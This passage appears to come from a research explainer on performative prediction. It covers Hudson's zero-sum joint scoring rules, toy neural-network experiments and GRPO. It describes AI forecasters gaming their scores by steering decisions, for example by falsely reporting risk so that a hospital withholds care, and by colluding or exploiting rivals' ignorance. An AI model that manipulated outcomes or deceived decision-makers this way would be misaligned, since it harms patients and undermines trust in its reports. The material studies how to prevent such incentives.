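### When a forecast changes the event

All of this assumes that the forecast doesn't affect what happens. In performative prediction it does, usually because people read the forecast and act on it. A forecast of high inflation can change how consumers spend, and a forecast of crime can change where the police patrol.

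*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance of dying is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. The table shows the expected Brier penalty for several forecasts.

| Forecast | Extra care? | Actual chance of death | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
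| 20% | No | 90% | 0.58 |
| 70% | No | 90% | 0.13 |
| 71% | Yes | 20% | 0.42 |
| 90% | Yes | 20% | 0.65 |

No forecast here is accurate once the hospital has acted on it. A forecast of exactly 70% scores best, but it is off by 20 percentage points and leads the hospital to withhold the extra care from the patient.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues call a forecast a fixed point if it still matches the forecaster's beliefs once made. They show that the report with the highest expected score generally doesn't match those beliefs. Even when fixed points exist, a forecaster under a proper score can do best by choosing a harmful one. Suppose a published forecast above 50% that a bank will fail starts a run, which makes the chance of failure 95%, while any lower forecast leaves it at 10%. Forecasts of 10% and 95% are both accurate, but the expected penalty is 0.09 for the first and 0.0475 for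 the second, so the forecaster expects a better score by causing the run. Under proper scores, honest forecasters expect to score better when outcomes are more predictable, and here the forecaster can choose the more predictable outcome.

Training on resolved questions gives a model no direct reward for such steering, since its forecasts can't change the past. Hudson lists several ways it could arise anyway. A model might search for the forecast with the highest expected score, or carry a habit learned from historical questions into situations where its forecasts have influence. Selection could also favour steering, because a company or contest that keeps the best-scoring forecasters will keep those whose forecasts happen to make events more predictable. CrunchDAO, for example, says the combined output of its contest is sold to traders and institutions, who can act on it. A single agent's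 effect on events there is probably slight.

### Two forecasters and one decision

One way to stop a forecast from influencing the event is to ask what would happen under each possible response. The hospital could ask for the chance of death with extra care and without it, then choose the better option. The forecast can affect the outcome only through this decision, so it has no further effect once the decision is given.

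But the forecaster can now influence the hospital's decision. If it honestly reports 20% with extra care and 90% without, the hospital provides the care and the forecaster's expected penalty is 0.16. If it falsely reports 95% with extra care, the hospital withholds the care and the expected penalty is 0.09. The lie goes undetected because no one receives the extra care. Hudson cites a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that no scoring rule treating all outcomes alike can prevent this when a single forecaster advises someone who always picks the best-looking action.

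Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and give each a peer score on the chosen action. The decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast for each action, then takes the action that looks best. Hudson proves that honesty is an equilibrium, and that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action it would choose if it knew the true probabilities.

The hospital example shows why. Suppose both forecasters know the true chances and the rival reports them honestly.

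- If the first forecaster claims 95% with extra care, the hospital believes the rival's 20% and provides the care. The liar scores 0.5625 worse than the rival.
- If it claims 10% without extra care, the hospital withholds the care, 90% of these patients die, and the liar scores 0.64 worse.
- If both claim 95% with extra care, the hospital withholds it and both score zero. Either one can then gain 0.5625 by switching to the truth.

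Steering towards a more predictable outcome improves both forecasters' scores by the same amount, so neither gains on the other.

Some remedies work with a single forecaster, but they have other requirements or limits. The decision-maker can choose every action with some probability, but here that means sometimes withholding care that would save a life. It can also reward the forecaster according to how good the outcome is, but then it must put a value on the outcome, in advance or afterwards. Hudson points out that this can fail if the outcome changes the decision-maker's preferences or its ability to report them. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* constructs a simple class of scoring rules that avoid the incentive to manipulate within its model of yes/no predictions. Hudson's rule needs neither random decisions nor values for the outcomes.

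Hudson also proves that essentially only the zero-sum form works. The paper's preprint, *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), states this for any symmetric rule under which every equilibrium leads to the decision-maker's best action. The published version narrows the claim to rules that also make honesty strictly best whichever action is taken, and that work for decision-makers with any consistent preferences. Each forecaster's score must then be a strictly proper score minus the average of the others' scores, plus at most a term that the forecaster's own report can't affect. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident when forecasts guide decisions.

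The theorem doesn't guarantee honest forecasts for actions that nobody takes. If extra care is always given, both forecasters could report a 100% chance of death without it when the true chance is 90%, and lose nothing. A decision-maker who randomizes among several acceptable actions gets honest forecasts for all of them and never has to take a disastrous one. A rule that picks any action on which the forecasters disagree makes honesty strictly best for every action, but in practice the slightest noise in the reports makes the choice almost random.

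A decision-maker can choose among many actions without getting a forecast for each. It can split the actions into two halves, ask what would happen if it chose from each half, and repeat with the better half. With 1,024 actions, this takes ten comparisons. Hudson shows that a single comparison is enough if a forecaster first predicts which action the decision-maker will choose, since the decision-maker can then compare that action with all the rest.

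### The toy experiments

Hudson tested the idea by training small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated network set the true probabilities. The simulated decision-maker usually chose actions with a high expected value but sometimes chose others. Hudson let the training signal pass through the decision so that a forecaster could learn to improve its score by changing what the decision-maker did.

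In the first experiment, a forecaster trained on its own score became the most accurate about the actions the decision-maker took. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Forecasters trained on the zero-sum score kept improving on both measures of accuracy, and the decision-maker got better results. The differences were statistically significant, and they held when the Brier score replaced the log score and when there were more than two forecasters.

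Hudson created the rival in two ways. One was an exact copy of the model whose forecast the training step treated as fixed. If D(a) is the chance of action a, and s(a) and s′(a) are the expected scores of the model and its copy on that action, the training objective is

Σ D(a) × [s(a) − s′(a)].

The model's forecast can affect D(a), but the difference in brackets is zero for identical copies, so the model gains nothing from changing the decision. It can still gain by raising s(a), which means being more accurate about likely actions. The other method used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, to produce two slightly different forecasts from one model.

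The second experiment began with forecasters that had already learned to steer. The exact copy worked about as well as blocking the training signal through the decision, as the formula suggests. The dropout version removed the steering faster and more completely than blocking the signal, and it improved the decision-maker's results more. Hudson speculates that this is because small disagreements give the more accurate forecaster an incentive to get a neglected action chosen.

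These experiments confirm that the zero-sum score removes an incentive that the experimenter built in. They don't show that language models would learn to steer in ordinary training, or that the method would work on real decisions with long-term consequences.

### The same cancellation in GRPO

GRPO's negative weight on groupmates' rewards, which ruined the survey answers, could be useful here. Suppose four rollouts advise the hospital together, the hospital makes one decision, and the developer scores all four on the result. A rollout that gets the hospital to withhold care raises its own expected score by 0.07 and its three groupmates' scores by 0.21 in total. Under GRPO, with α = −1/3, these two gains cancel. With a baseline from outside the group, the rollout would keep the full 0.07, and under Team-GRPO it would get credit for 0.28.

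This is an inference from Gao and colleagues' identity, not something they or Hudson tested. It also depends on the rollouts sharing one decision, and so facing the same consequences. If the developer simulates a separate hospital for each rollout, a rollout that steers its own hospital improves only its own score, and GRPO's comparison of rollouts rewards it for steering.

### Collusion, unequal information and copies

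Hudson's theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities for every action, cares only about its score and treats the others' reports as fixed, but each of these assumptions can fail.

Collusion is less of a problem under a zero-sum score than in a market. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) tests whether language models learn to collude as traders and price-setters, including models trained with GRPO against copies of themselves. Sellers who collude can all profit at their customers' expense, but forecasters under a zero-sum score can't all gain, because their scores add up to zero. If two forecasters agree to tell the same lie, each scores zero, as they would if both were honest, so the score neither rewards nor penalizes them jointly for lying. The decision-maker's only protection is that one forecaster might betray the other, and that protection fails if both have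 some outside reason to prefer a particular decision. With three or more forecasters, two could also work together against a third.

Unequal information is a more serious weakness. Suppose the first forecaster knows that the chance of death is 20% with extra care and 90% without, while its rival wrongly believes it is 50% with and 40% without. The hospital uses the lower figure for each option, so if both report honestly, it provides the care. The first forecaster then expects to beat its rival by (0.5 − 0.2)², or 0.09. If the first forecaster instead reports 50% with extra care, the hospital withholds the care, and the forecaster expects to win by (0.9 − 0.4)², or 0.25. The better-informed forecaster gains by steering the hospital towards the option its rival understands least. A fixed benchmark causes the same problem. Against a rival that always reports 50%, an honest forecaster expects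 to win by 0.09 if the hospital provides the care and 0.16 if it doesn't.

Hudson looked for a rule that would work with private information and didn't find one. In a progress report on *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI*, a page on the research-funding site Manifund, Hudson calls such a rule unlikely to exist without unrealistic further assumptions. Hudson also reports that differences in information had no effect in the toy model. This is limited reassurance, because dropout gives both forecasters small, random handicaps, while the forecaster in the hospital example has a large and predictable advantage.

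Using two copies of one model is the natural way to give both forecasters the same information, and it avoids training a second model. However, the theorem relies on a forecaster reasoning that it will win if it tells the truth while its rival lies. A model that expects its copy to do whatever it does would conclude that both will always score zero, so it would see no advantage in honesty. Hudson's experiments avoid this during training by holding the copy's forecast fixed, but a model that reasons about its own situation after training might not treat that forecast as fixed.

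The theorem also covers only influence through the decision. A forecasting agent that can trade, publish or send messages has other ways to affect events. If it reports 90% and its rival reports 60%, making the event happen raises its zero-sum score, because its own accuracy improves more than its rival's.
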